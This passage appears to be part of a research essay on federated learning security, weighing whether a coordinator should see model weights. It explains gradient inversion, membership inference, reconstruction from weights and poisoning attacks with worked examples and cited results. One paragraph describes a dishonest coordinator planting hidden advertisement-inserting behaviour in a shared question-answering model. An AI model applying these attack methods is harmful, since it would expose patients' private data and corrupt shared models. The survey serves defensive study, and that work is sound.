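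With 1,024 images, this attack lowered the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 and 21 for two ordinary transfer attacks using the same images. Having most of the weights helped, but the coordinator also maliciously altered the gradients it returned to the clients so that their input layers became more like its replacement. When it left the gradients alone, the attack lowered accuracy by only 13 points with 4,096 images, compared with 24 and 25 for the ordinary attacks. In this experiment, an honest-but-curious coordinator would have done better to ignore the layers it held and train a complete substitute.

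Fan and colleagues did not test an attacker with all the weights, so their results don't show how much the missing layers protected the model. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) makes that comparison, with clients as the attackers. It simulates trusted hardware that hides only the layers nearest the input, so an attacker can't follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels. Under projected gradient descent, hiding these layers raised a large image model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 1.2 to 99.2 per cent, although they made up only about 1 per cent of the model.

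That would hide the boundary with very little overhead if it held up. But the attackers replaced the hidden layers with a random, untrained substitute, whereas Fan's coordinator trained its replacement, as a serious attacker would. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack is possible and that their method doesn't protect against attackers who don't need the gradients, such as those who only make queries.

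No newer test appears to treat the coordinator of ordinary federated learning as the attacker. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) studies attacks on a finished model whose owners hold different information about the same people, but the attacker is one of the data owners and the coordinator follows the protocol. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey from September, attributes attacks with adversarial examples from inside a project to clients. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) says that only a few researchers have tried to strengthen such attacks in federated learning.

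### Where secrecy is worth paying for

Hiding the weights from the coordinator does little to protect an ordinary image classifier trained without adversarial training. An attacker can usually find similar photographs, train a substitute, and use it to fool the original model nearly as often as they could with the weights. Hiding the weights also does little if anyone can submit unlimited queries, or if so many clients have the weights that the coordinator could get them from one of them.

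The case for secrecy is stronger when there are few clients, the data are rare, and the clients have trained the model to resist attacks. With few clients, there are few other copies to steal. When the data are rare, an attacker can't easily train a good substitute, and a poor one is much less useful against an adversarially trained model. The three hospitals could meet all three conditions, if none of them colludes with the coordinator and outsiders can't query their software freely. A fraud model shared by a few banks could meet them too.

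The missing experiment would train a model on medical scans from a handful of hospitals, with and without adversarial training, and test how well three versions of the coordinator could attack it. The first would have the final weights. The second would have only public scans, knowledge of the training method and a limited number of queries, and it would train its substitute model as robustly as the hospitals trained theirs. The third would have everything the second had, plus one hospital's scans. The results should include how often each version succeeds at several sizes of change to the scans, including changes too small for a radiologist to notice. If the coordinator with the weights succeeded far more often than the other two, the hospitals would have a reason to put effort into hiding them.

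## Whether the model gives away the data

The weights can help a coordinator fool the model, and may also help it recover the scans. If so, hiding the data while showing the model protects much less than it seems to. The data could leak from a single hospital's update, from the sum of all the hospitals' updates, or from the finished model.

### What a single update reveals

Gradient inversion means working back from a gradient to the data that produced it. In the simplest case, this takes one division. A neuron in a linear layer computes

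z = w·x + b,

where x is the input, w the weights and b a constant called the bias. Let e be the error signal, meaning how fast the loss changes with z. The chain rule then gives

gradient for w = e·x and gradient for b = e.

If the input is (2, 5) and the error is 0.3, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, 5), and the coordinator can do this without knowing the error or the weights. If the client instead sends its changed weights after one training step, the learning rate multiplies both gradients and cancels out in the division. When a network's first layer is linear, the input is the whole list of pixel values, so a client that trains on one image at a time reveals that image.

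Training on several examples at once mixes them in the result. Suppose the client adds a second input, (4, 1), with an error of 0.1. The gradients add up to (1.0, 1.6) and 0.4, and dividing the first by the second gives (2.5, 4), which is three quarters of the first input plus one quarter of the second. Bouros and Liavas (2026) show in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the result is always a mixture of the inputs whose shares add up to one, though shares can be negative. Hospital A's update in the first section was (4, −1, −3), which gives a size of −1.33 and a brightness of 0.33. No scan has a negative size, so the coordinator can tell that this is a mixture, but not which scans went into it.

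But a layer has many neurons, and they respond to different inputs. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. An input for which it outputs zero adds nothing to its gradient. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the division returns exactly that image. The coordinator can then use its copy of the model to calculate what that image contributed to every other neuron's gradient, and subtract it. In the example, once the coordinator has recovered (2, 5) from another neuron, the subtraction leaves a weight gradient of (0.4, 0.1) and a bias gradient of 0.1, and the division gives (4, 1).

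Gradient matching, which Zhu, Liu and Han introduced in 2019, also works on networks without a linear first layer. The attacker starts with a random image x′ and a guessed label y′, calculates the gradient they would produce, and keeps changing the image to reduce

‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²,

where g is the client's gradient. When the two gradients agree, x′ often looks like the private image. With larger batches, many different sets of images produce nearly the same gradient, so attackers narrow the choice by preferring smooth pictures. For a single image they can often read the label directly from the gradient of the last layer, as Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues explain. They don't need the exact batch size either. Bouros and Liavas found that guessing somewhat too high generally did no harm.

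### Recovery rates in 2026

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, turned the divide-and-subtract procedure into an automatic attack. Before subtracting an image, the attack checks that some label would produce the gradient the coordinator received, which weeds out mixtures. The honest-but-curious coordinator in their tests only watches. The malicious one adjusts the first layer beforehand, using one batch of similar data, so that more neurons respond to just a few images. The table shows the percentage of a batch that each recovered exactly:

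| Data | Coordinator | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | curious | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | curious | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| MNIST digits | curious | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Motion records from phones | curious | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | malicious | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Motion records from phones | malicious | 100 | 100 | 100 |

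The summary figure of 94 to 100 per cent for a curious coordinator and batches of up to 128 therefore holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for most of the other data.

The attack assumes that the network starts with a fully connected ReLU layer and that the client takes a single training step per round. The coordinator also attacked a network with random starting weights, so the results are little evidence about later rounds. Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave to future work. The attack recovers unusual images first, because they activate neurons that few other images activate. This should still worry a hospital, since the unusual images in a medical dataset could come from patients with rare conditions.

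Tables of numbers once seemed safer than pictures, partly because an attacker can't tell a real record from a plausible mixture of several by looking at it. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that removes this obstacle for a malicious coordinator. The coordinator sets up the model's first layer so that its neurons divide the space of possible records into thin slices, and an algebraic test shows when a slice contains exactly one record. The attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's income records in 11 rounds, with no false ones. An earlier attack took 20 rounds, and after four rounds about 430 of its roughly 1,400 reconstructions were wrong, and the attacker couldn't tell which. The new attack needs a fully connected network and a client that trains on the same full dataset in every round and doesn't inspect the model it receives.

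*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a curious coordinator can reconstruct a client's training text, using Gemma 3 4B, a language model with about four billion weights. The gradient of an attention layer limits the directions in which the layer's inputs can point, and the attack searches for words that fit these limits. With sequences of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), the reconstruction shared 98.8 per cent of its tokens with the original when the client trained on one sequence, and 92.2 per cent when it trained on eight. The attacker has to know the number and length of the sequences. The total number of tokens also has to stay below the width of the model's layers, because otherwise the gradient no longer limits the possible inputs.

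### Who was in the training data

Even a coordinator that never saw an update would have the finished model, and might be able to use it to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. This is called membership inference. If everyone in a study has a tumour, knowing that a patient took part reveals the diagnosis.

An attacker who already has a scan can measure its distance from the decision boundary and guess that the model trained on it if the distance exceeds some threshold. This works because training lowers the loss on each training example, which tends to push the boundary away from it, so training examples are on average further from the boundary than new ones. In 2020, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* that this method worked about as well as attacks that used the model's confidence scores.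 They needed only the model's answers, because they could estimate the distance with Chen and colleagues' query method. Of the defences they tried, only differential privacy and a strong penalty on large weights stopped all their attacks.

A simple threshold makes many mistakes, since an obvious tumour is far from the boundary whether or not the model was trained on it. Stronger attacks therefore train reference models with and without the scan. Suppose the scan lies 0.20 from the hospitals' boundary. If it lies about 0.19 from the boundary of models trained without it, the attacker has learned almost nothing, but if it lies only 0.08 from their boundary, the scan was probably in the training data. Nicholas Carlini, Steve Chien and colleagues made this kind of comparison standard in 2021, using confidence instead of distance. They also argued that an attack should be judged by how many members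 it identifies while almost never flagging a non-member. On CIFAR-10, their attack identified about 8 per cent of members while wrongly flagging one in a thousand non-members.

In 2025, Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues ran such attacks on language models at a much larger scale. The attacks worked, but only modestly under realistic training conditions. A hospital's model is trained many times on the same few scans, so it is probably more exposed than a language model trained on most of its text only once.

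### Rebuilding examples from the weights

Membership inference requires a candidate scan. Reconstruction from weights doesn't. It relies on a theorem about certain ReLU networks that have trained for a long time on two classes and classify every training example correctly. Up to their overall scale, the weights θ approach a solution of

θ = λ₁y₁∇f(x₁) + λ₂y₂∇f(x₂) + …

Here f is the model's score, ∇f is its gradient with respect to the weights, and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Each λ is zero except for the training examples whose scores are closest to a tie, so the finished weights are a sum of contributions from those examples. An attacker can search for images whose contributions would add up to the same weights.

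For a linear classifier without a bias, f is w·x and its gradient is simply x. If the examples at the margin are (3, 1) in one class and (1, 3) in the other, training ends up at

w = 0.25·(3, 1) − 0.25·(1, 3) = (0.5, −0.5).

But the points (4, 2) and (2, 4) give the same weights. Two weights can't determine four coordinates. A large network trained on few images can have more weights than the images have pixel values. In 2022, Niv Haim, Gal Vardi and colleagues used a network with about four million weights, trained on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs with about 1.5 million pixel values in total. They recovered recognisable copies of dozens of the photographs from the weights alone. Later work extended the method to more than two classes and to small classifiers built on top of large pretrained image models, which is a common way to make a medical classifier.

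Even with more equations than unknowns, the answer may not be unique. In *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), Yehonatan Refael, Guy Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that infinitely many other datasets can satisfy the equation, including some very different from the real one. An attacker with no idea what the data look like can't tell which dataset is real. Refael and colleagues also found that longer training made networks less vulnerable, although it should make the equation hold more exactly. These results are only partly reassuring for the hospitals, because their coordinator knows what scans look like. Nobody seems to have demonstrated the attack on a classifier trained on thousands of full-size scans, so for now it is mainly a reason for caution with small datasets.

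### What secure aggregation leaves exposed

Secure aggregation stops any attack that needs one hospital's update on its own, and hides which hospital a recovered record came from. But if all clients take one training step from the same weights, the sum the coordinator gets is the gradient of one large batch. Four clients with 32 photographs each give the coordinator a batch of 128, the size at which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's curious coordinator recovered 94.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Adding up small batches would therefore give three hospitals little protection.

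An attack on text that made the news in November 2026 shows the same weakness. Antipov (2026) reported it on the Russian site SecurityLab under the headline *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам* ("80% of other people's texts were read without access to the originals"). The figure comes from *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), where it is 80.2 per cent in the best case. The attacker is a client that follows the protocol. It compares the global model before and after a round to get the average gradient, then subtracts its own contribution. A coordinator using secure aggregation sees the same kind of average, so the attack should work for it too.

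The attacker first reads the clients' words from the non-zero entries in the gradient of the input layer. It then uses the language model to propose sentences made of these words, and checks whether the gradient each sentence would produce is present in the average. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from the average and starts again. In one test, four clients each trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on 32 sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word, and seven more passes recovered another 49.

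With 512 sentences of at most eight tokens, the attack recovered a little over 40 per cent, and with the largest totals it recovered almost nothing. The full attack works only on language models with a particular internal layout. A reduced version for GPT-2, which has a more common layout, accepted 57 sentences across all tests, and 38 of them were right. The abstract gives a precision of 100 per cent, but with sentences of up to 96 tokens, a third of the accepted ones were wrong. Antipov's report is more careful than its headline, and in it he points out that the attack doesn't give every participant access to everyone's documents.

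Malicious coordinators have extracted more than those that follow the protocol. In 2022, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed that a coordinator can send different models to different clients so that only the target contributes to the relevant part of the sum. Three hospitals can prevent this by comparing fingerprints of the models they receive. That check doesn't help if the coordinator sends everyone the same altered model. Several research groups have designed such models to keep individual examples separable even after the updates are added up. The hospitals would have to inspect the weights to find these alterations, and some are hard to spot. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also cite work showing that secure aggregation alone doesn't prevent membership inference.

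### Are these settings realistic?

Defenders of federated learning can fairly reply that the most impressive results depend on small batches, fully connected layers or a single training step. A hospital that trains a convolutional network on several hundred scans per step, for many steps per round, doesn't match any case in the table above.

However, the coordinator often chooses the network, the batch size and the number of steps, so the hospitals would have to insist on safe settings. Attacks have also improved quickly. One from 2024 recovered batches of about 25 images using what a curious coordinator would see. Its successor reached about 65 in 2025, and the 2026 attack reached 128 for some data with a network of the same width. For text, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered sentences from four times as many tokens as earlier methods could handle in principle. Running several training steps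 per round didn't protect the data in their tests, where the recovery rate was the same in all 20 combinations of step count and learning rate.

### What noise can and can't guarantee

Differential privacy doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. In the first example, noise of 0.1 could turn the weight gradient into (0.7, 1.4) and the bias gradient into 0.2, so dividing them would give (3.5, 7) instead of (2, 5). If the noise protects the updates before the coordinator can read them, the guarantee also covers the sums and the finished model, because nothing calculated from the protected values can reveal more than they do.

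If δ is negligible, differential privacy limits the share of members that a membership inference attack can identify to e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members. When ε is 1, an attack that wrongly identifies 1 per cent of non-members can find at most about 2.7 per cent of members. At the privacy level of Google's new keyboard system, the limit for the same error rate is above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. Actual attacks usually find far fewer members than the limit allows, so even weak guarantees tend to help in practice.

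Tests with noise but without a formal guarantee are harder to interpret. In Shrikanth and colleagues' experiments, every amount of noise they tried cut exact recovery from 78 per cent to zero, while clipping alone had no effect. In Kalikman and colleagues' tests, any noise also cut an earlier text attack's recovery to zero. But their own attack, designed to tolerate noise, still recovered 71 per cent of the tokens of a single sequence at the highest noise level, and 19 per cent for batches of eight. In a separate test, noise ten times as strong had barely affected how well the model learned, so there was room to add more. The failure of one attack at a given noise level is little evidence that the next attack will fail.

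More noise costs accuracy. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that the standard method of clipping and noise greatly reduced what an attacker could reconstruct from images, with a moderate loss of accuracy. A variant that replaces the noise with an extra penalty during training kept the accuracy but didn't stop the reconstruction. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, explain why the loss of accuracy may persist however long training lasts. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, they bound the remaining gap by

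η·l·a²·σ² / 2c,

where η is the learning rate, a the clipping limit, σ the noise level, and l and c describe how steeply the bowl curves. Doubling the noise quadruples the bound. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that training still moves in the right direction, and report a better balance than existing defences on chest X-rays among other data. Their safety argument covers reconstruction under assumptions about the gradients, which is a weaker promise than a limit on what anyone can learn about a patient.

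### When hiding the boundary also protects the data

The data are safe from the attacks in this section only if the coordinator can read neither the updates nor the model, as when the hospitals hold the decryption key and the coordinator only adds encrypted updates. If it can read the updates, it can do the simple division without seeing the weights. Encrypting the updates doesn't protect training data that the model has memorised if the coordinator ends up with a readable copy. Even when both stay hidden, a coordinator that can query the finished model can measure how far a scan is from the model's decision boundary and use that distance to test whether a patient took part.

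Hiding the decision boundary protects privacy most when differential privacy would reduce the model's accuracy too much, as it often does with a few hospitals and a few hundred patients. These projects also run the greatest risk of leaking patient data, since a large network can memorise a small dataset. With thousands of patients and a small ε, the hospitals could show the coordinator the boundary without revealing much about any individual. Their only remaining reason to hide it would be to make the model harder to fool.

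It is still unknown how often the weights of a real medical model reveal whose data trained it, but hospitals could find out with data they already have. They could train the kind of classifier they intend to use, give one attacker its weights and another only its answers, and ask both to pick out the participants from a list of patients. If the attacker with the weights found many more participants at a false-positive rate of, say, one in a thousand, then hiding the decision boundary would also protect the data. Repeating the test at different stages of training, with single updates and with sums from three, ten and a hundred clients, would show how much aggregation helps. Patients with rare conditions need separate figures, because attackers could identify nearly all of them even if the average across all patients were low.

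## Whether a coordinator that cannot read the model can protect it

Hiding the updates and the model from the coordinator makes the scans safer, but it also makes sabotage harder to notice. A client can poison the model by training on false data or by sending a made-up update. The coordinator usually defends against this by comparing the updates and discounting any that look out of place, which it can't do if it can't see them.

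### The median of five updates

Suppose two more hospitals, D and E, join the project, and all five have the same number of scans. The toy model is at (2, 2, −2), and E sends a false update. These are the changes each hospital proposes:

| Hospital | Size weight | Brightness weight | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | −1.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
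| E (false) | −21 | −28 | 16 |
| Average | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |

Adding the average gives the model (−1, −2, 0), which classifies almost every scan as "healthy". The coordinate-wise median is the middle value of each column after sorting. The size weights in order are −21, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so their median is 1, and it would still be 1 if E had sent −21 million. Adding the medians gives (3, 4, −3.5), the working classifier from the first section.

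Under secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the sum, (−15, −20, 10). Five honest hospitals that each sent (−3, −4, 2) would produce the same sum, but then the median would be (−3, −4, 2). Updates with different medians can have the same sum, so the coordinator can't work out the median from the sum.

Other robust rules need the individual updates too. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each column and averages the rest, where f is the maximum number of false updates expected. Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients, and keeps only the update with the smallest total. With five hospitals and one false update, Krum uses two neighbours. With three hospitals it uses none, so there is no basis for choosing an update.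 The median can still cope with one false update out of three, but an honest hospital with unusual patients may look as suspicious as a dishonest one.

### Proofs about hidden updates

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the coordinator that a statement about its hidden update is true, without revealing anything else about the update. The statement is usually that the update's length, or its largest entry, is below a fixed limit.

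The honest updates in the table have lengths between about 2.4 and 3.5, while E's is about 38. With a limit of 4, E couldn't produce a valid proof for that update, but it could shrink the update to a length of 4 and keep the direction. The average would then be about (0.76, 1.02, −0.87), roughly half of the honest hospitals' average of (1.5, 2, −1.5). E would slow the model's progress instead of ruining the model, and it could do the same again in the next round.

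These proofs used to require clients to send a lot of data. In tests of *RoFL* (2021), each client sent 75 megabytes to prove a limit on the length of an update with 262,000 values, 72 times as much as without protection. Proving a limit on the largest value instead took 51 megabytes.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the number of times the coordinator has to wait for replies. Clients encrypt their updates, the coordinator adds up the encrypted updates, and a second, much smaller aggregation adds up the keys needed to decrypt the total. Each client proves that it did its part correctly. This takes three rounds of messages per aggregation, while the best earlier system with similar guarantees needs 9 to 13 for a thousand clients. Computing a sum was up to 8.9 times faster. When Armadillo detects cheating, it removes the cheater's contribution and continues,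 whereas some older systems stop, which lets a single malicious client block the training.

Malicious clients can then influence the result only by misreporting within the permitted range. The privacy proof assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol, and the tests assumed that at most 5 per cent of clients were malicious. The coordinator can read the sum of the updates, so this method hides individual updates but not the decision boundary.

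### Checks by several servers

Several servers can also apply a robust rule together without any of them seeing the updates. In Kasyap and colleagues' system, clients encrypt their updates under a key that the servers share. Sorting encrypted values is very slow, so the system multiplies them by a secret positive number before decrypting them. If the number is 7, size weights of 1, 2, 1, 2 and −21 become 7, 14, 7, 14 and −147. The servers can then identify extreme values and leave them out of the total without learning the original values.

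However, multiplication hides the values but not their ratios. The simplest attack in the previous section needs only ratios, because it divides one part of a gradient by another. A design like this could therefore leak a scan if a server saw many entries of one hospital's update multiplied by the same number.

Kasyap and colleagues report that their system is up to 100 times faster than Prio and 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier multi-server systems. It supports several robust aggregation rules and checks that the servers apply them correctly. The updates stay private unless all the servers collude.

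*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allows for a majority of malicious clients, as long as most of the servers are honest. The servers sort the hidden updates into groups of similar ones and average each group separately. Each client gets back only its own group's average, so the servers don't have to decide which group is malicious. Training a medium-sized image network on CIFAR-10 took 48 seconds and 5,909 megabytes per round, compared with 24 seconds and 758 megabytes without protection.

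The grouping creates a privacy risk of its own. If an honest hospital is grouped with malicious ones, they can recover its update by subtracting their own updates from the group's average. With three hospitals, even a correct grouping could leave one training alone.

Several servers can compute jointly fairly quickly if they all follow the protocol. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) reports less than 30 seconds for the secure computations for a traffic-sign model with about 1.7 million weights. Protecting against servers that cheat takes longer, although much of the extra work can happen in advance, while the vehicles that supply the data are parked.

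Ma and colleagues object that companies rarely have independent servers. One company's servers aren't really separate, and placing some elsewhere adds work and risk. The hospitals are better placed because each could run one of the servers. In Kasyap and colleagues' design, a hospital would then need to trust only its own server to keep its update private.

Trusted hardware could make most of the cryptography unnecessary. A program inside it could read the updates, take the median and release only the result, but the hospitals would have to rely on hardware that people with physical access have broken.

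### Noise from shared secrets

In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) let a single coordinator see each client's update only after noise is added. Each pair of clients uses a shared secret to generate noise that cancels in the sum, as in secure aggregation. But this noise is only large enough for differential privacy, so an extreme update can still stand out. Each client may also add a little noise that doesn't cancel.

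The median copes badly with this noise. It treats each column separately, so small errors in hundreds of thousands of columns add up. Allouah and colleagues therefore designed a filter that looks at whole updates:

1. It finds the direction in which the updates differ most from one another.
2. It reduces the weight of the updates that contribute most to that difference.
3. It repeats this until it has removed enough weight, and returns the weighted average from the step at which the updates agreed best.

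They prove that the method is differentially private even if the malicious clients tell the coordinator all their secrets. They also prove how much error it adds for a simple bowl-shaped loss. In the table, d is the number of weights in the model, n the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones. The last two columns compare the errors with the case where a trusted coordinator adds the noise, ignoring constant factors:

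| Who adds the noise | Error grows with | 100 clients, 5 malicious | 3 clients, 1 malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each client separately | d/(n·ε²) | 100 | 3 |
| Clients with shared secrets | (f + 1)·d/(n²·ε²) | 6 | 2 |
| A trusted coordinator | d/(n²·ε²) | 1 | 1 |

The first and last rows are for projects without malicious clients. The benefit is large with a hundred clients and small with three. The error grows with f partly because, if the coordinator discards E's update, the noise that the others share with E no longer cancels.

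The proofs assume that the coordinator follows the protocol, that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and that the coordinator knows an upper limit on their number. They also assume limits on the size of each gradient and on how much the honest clients' gradients differ. If those differences are large and some clients are malicious, part of the error remains no matter how long training lasts.

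In tests with 100 clients, five of them malicious, the method reached 83 per cent accuracy on MNIST digits and 72 per cent on pictures of clothes. Both figures equalled the accuracy with a trusted coordinator and no attackers. When the malicious clients colluded with the coordinator, accuracy on MNIST fell by 8 percentage points. When each client added noise separately, accuracy rarely exceeded 30 per cent.

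The tests used very loose privacy parameters, with ε between 26 and 40. At ε = 26.4, the definition of differential privacy allows one client's data to make some result almost 300 billion times more likely, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Allouah and colleagues protected everything a client held, which is harder than protecting one patient, but their experiments don't show that the method works at a level of privacy a hospital would want. The coordinator also has the model, as in ordinary federated averaging.

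### Poisoned updates that pass the checks

A coordinator that can read every update may still miss an attack. Zhao, Shi and colleagues, in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, tested an attack whose updates stay within the range that a defence accepts and push the model off course over many rounds. They simulated at least a thousand clients, with the attacker controlling fewer than half. The table shows the share of test images that the resulting models got wrong:

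| Defence | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 38% | 84% |
| Trimmed mean | 69% | 90% |
| Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates | 14% | 46% |
| FLAME | 2% | 18% |
| RoseAgg | 2% | 20% |

An error rate of 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 is no better than guessing. FLAME, which groups updates and treats the smallest group as suspect, and RoseAgg, which gives suspicious updates less influence, had much lower error rates. But no defence in the comparison was best against every attack. Under an older attack on CIFAR-10, FLAME's error rate rose to 77 per cent, while the median's was 13 per cent.

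All these defences had full access to the updates. A private version of the median would have the same weakness as the ordinary one, so the hospitals may lose less protection than it seems by using a coordinator that cannot read their updates. They do lose flexibility, because a private system can apply only the rules its designers built into it, while a coordinator that can read the updates can switch to another defence when a new attack appears.

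### Inspecting noisy copies

When the model itself stays encrypted, as in POSEIDON, nobody can easily tell whether training is going well or when to stop. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, propose to release noisy copies along the way. Training continues on the exact, encrypted model, so the noise in the copies never affects it. An inspection works as follows:

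1. The coordinator copies the encrypted global model and adds random noise to the copy without decrypting it.
2. All the clients use their shares of the key to decrypt the copy together.
3. The clients test the copy, for example on scans they have set aside.

They compared this with ordinary training in which each client adds noise to its update in every round. The data came from FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes, with each client holding one person's handwriting. A hundred clients took part, five per round, for 500 rounds. Test loss measures how bad the model's answers are, and random guessing would score about 4.1. Lower figures are better for both loss and ε:

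| Method | Noise level | Test loss | Estimated ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in every update | high | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| Encrypted training, only the final model released | high | 1.09 | 4.32 |
| Noise in every update | low | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| Encrypted training, only the final model released | low | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| Encrypted training, a copy released every round | low | 0.86 | 8.43 |

The most impressive results, a loss of 1.09 against 2.37 and an ε of 4.32 against 7.26, therefore come from training without inspections. Inspecting every round removed most of the privacy advantage, and inspecting less often preserved more of it.

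Yıldırım and colleagues estimated the values of ε from attacks and did not prove them. They trained 4,000 models, each with one of two possible datasets for a target client, and had an attacker guess which dataset each model was trained with. They calculated the ε that best explained the attacker's mistakes. A better attacker might make fewer mistakes, which would mean a higher ε. They ran the main experiments without encryption because 4,000 encrypted runs would have taken too long. In a separate simulation, the encryption's rounding errors and approximations made little difference after the early rounds.

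Part of the advantage depends on the coordinator not colluding with anyone. The coordinator generates the noise, so if a client gives it a decrypted copy, it can subtract the noise and get the exact model. Yıldırım and colleagues suggest that every client could contribute some of the noise instead. But if all the other clients colluded with the coordinator, they could subtract their shares, and in the hundred-client test only a hundredth of the noise variance would be left to protect the remaining client.

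The coordinator doesn't see the decrypted copies. The hospitals could send them to it, but a copy accurate enough to be worth testing would probably have nearly the same decision boundary as the real model. A noisy copy can show that the model has got worse, but not which hospital caused the problem. *FLSSM* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving trusted supervisors shares of a secret that lets them open the clients' individual models after an attack. The hospitals would have to trust enough of the supervisors not to open the models without good reason.

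### When the coordinator cheats

So far the coordinator has protected the model from the clients, but it also produces the new model in every round, so it can corrupt the model as well as read it. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (June 2026), Zhu, Dai and colleagues showed that a dishonest coordinator could hide unwanted behaviour in a shared question-answering model without having the clients' data. The model inserted advertisements into some of its answers and otherwise worked normally, so ordinary accuracy tests would probably not have revealed the change. They conclude that protecting privacy is not enough to make federated training secure.

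Verifiable aggregation lets the clients check that the coordinator really combined their updates as agreed. Many systems use commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. To commit to a value m, a hospital picks a random number o and publishes

m·G + o·H,

where G and H are public elements of a mathematical group in which addition is easy but nobody can feasibly work out how H relates to G. The commitment doesn't reveal m, and the hospital can't later claim that it contained a different value.

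Commitments can be added without opening them. Suppose the hospitals commit to 4, 7 and 1 with the random numbers 9, 2 and 5:

(4G + 9H) + (7G + 2H) + (1G + 5H) = 12G + 16H.

The coordinator announces the total, 12, and the total of the random numbers, 16. Anyone can add up the published commitments and check that they match these totals. If the coordinator announced 13 instead of 12, the check would fail. The hospitals sign their commitments so that the coordinator can't invent or replace any. This also works with secure aggregation, because the coordinator needs only the two totals.

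Proving that the coordinator applied a robust rule is harder. For every weight in the model, a proof of the median has to show that the sorting was correct without revealing the order. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that is easier to prove. Each client scales its update to a fixed length before sending it. The coordinator averages the scaled updates and measures how closely each one points in the direction of the average, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite. It rejects updates that score below a threshold and averages the rest. In the five-hospital example, the honest updates score between 0.94 and 0.99 and the false one scores −0.98.

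The coordinator then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it did all this correctly. Other people can check the proof without learning the updates or how many the coordinator rejected. Keeping the rejections secret also makes it harder for attackers to find out how far they can go before their updates are rejected. Accuracy fell by less than 4 per cent on average under the attacks Lesaignoux and colleagues tested, and producing and checking the proofs took minutes.

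But their coordinator reads every update. They left privacy from the coordinator out of this design because solving all three problems at once was too much for one paper. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* reports that even a simpler protocol needed more computing and communication in its verifiable version and its version for malicious coordinators than in its basic one, in simulated training on brain recordings.

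Verification would catch a coordinator that replaced the final average with its own model. It wouldn't catch a hidden behaviour that a client introduced through an update the rule accepted, because the coordinator would have followed the rule correctly.

### Who needs to read the model

The hospitals can use the model's answers alone to measure accuracy and decide when to stop training. Filtering out extreme updates requires comparing updates, which several servers can do together without reading them. Somebody probably has to open the individual updates to find out which hospital sent a bad one, but only after something has gone wrong.

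The strongest reason to read the weights is to search for hidden behaviour, since a test that checks only the model's answers can easily miss the one input that triggers it. A hospital or an independent auditor can do this search, as well as the simulated privacy attacks mentioned earlier. The hospitals therefore need somebody competent who can read the model, but it doesn't have to be the coordinator. Keeping the model encrypted from everyone, even after training, makes these checks much harder.

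To measure how much protection hospitals would lose by hiding their updates and the model from the coordinator, researchers could train a medical classifier among five hospitals, one of which tries to poison it and knows which defence it faces. They would compare a coordinator that reads everything and may change its defence at any time with three private methods: proofs of each update's length, a robust rule run jointly by the hospitals' own servers, and noisy copies. They should report the final accuracy, whether hidden behaviour survived, and how often each defence rejected an honest hospital with unusual patients. If the coordinator that reads everything did no better than the private methods, the hospitals would have no security reason to show it their updates or the model.
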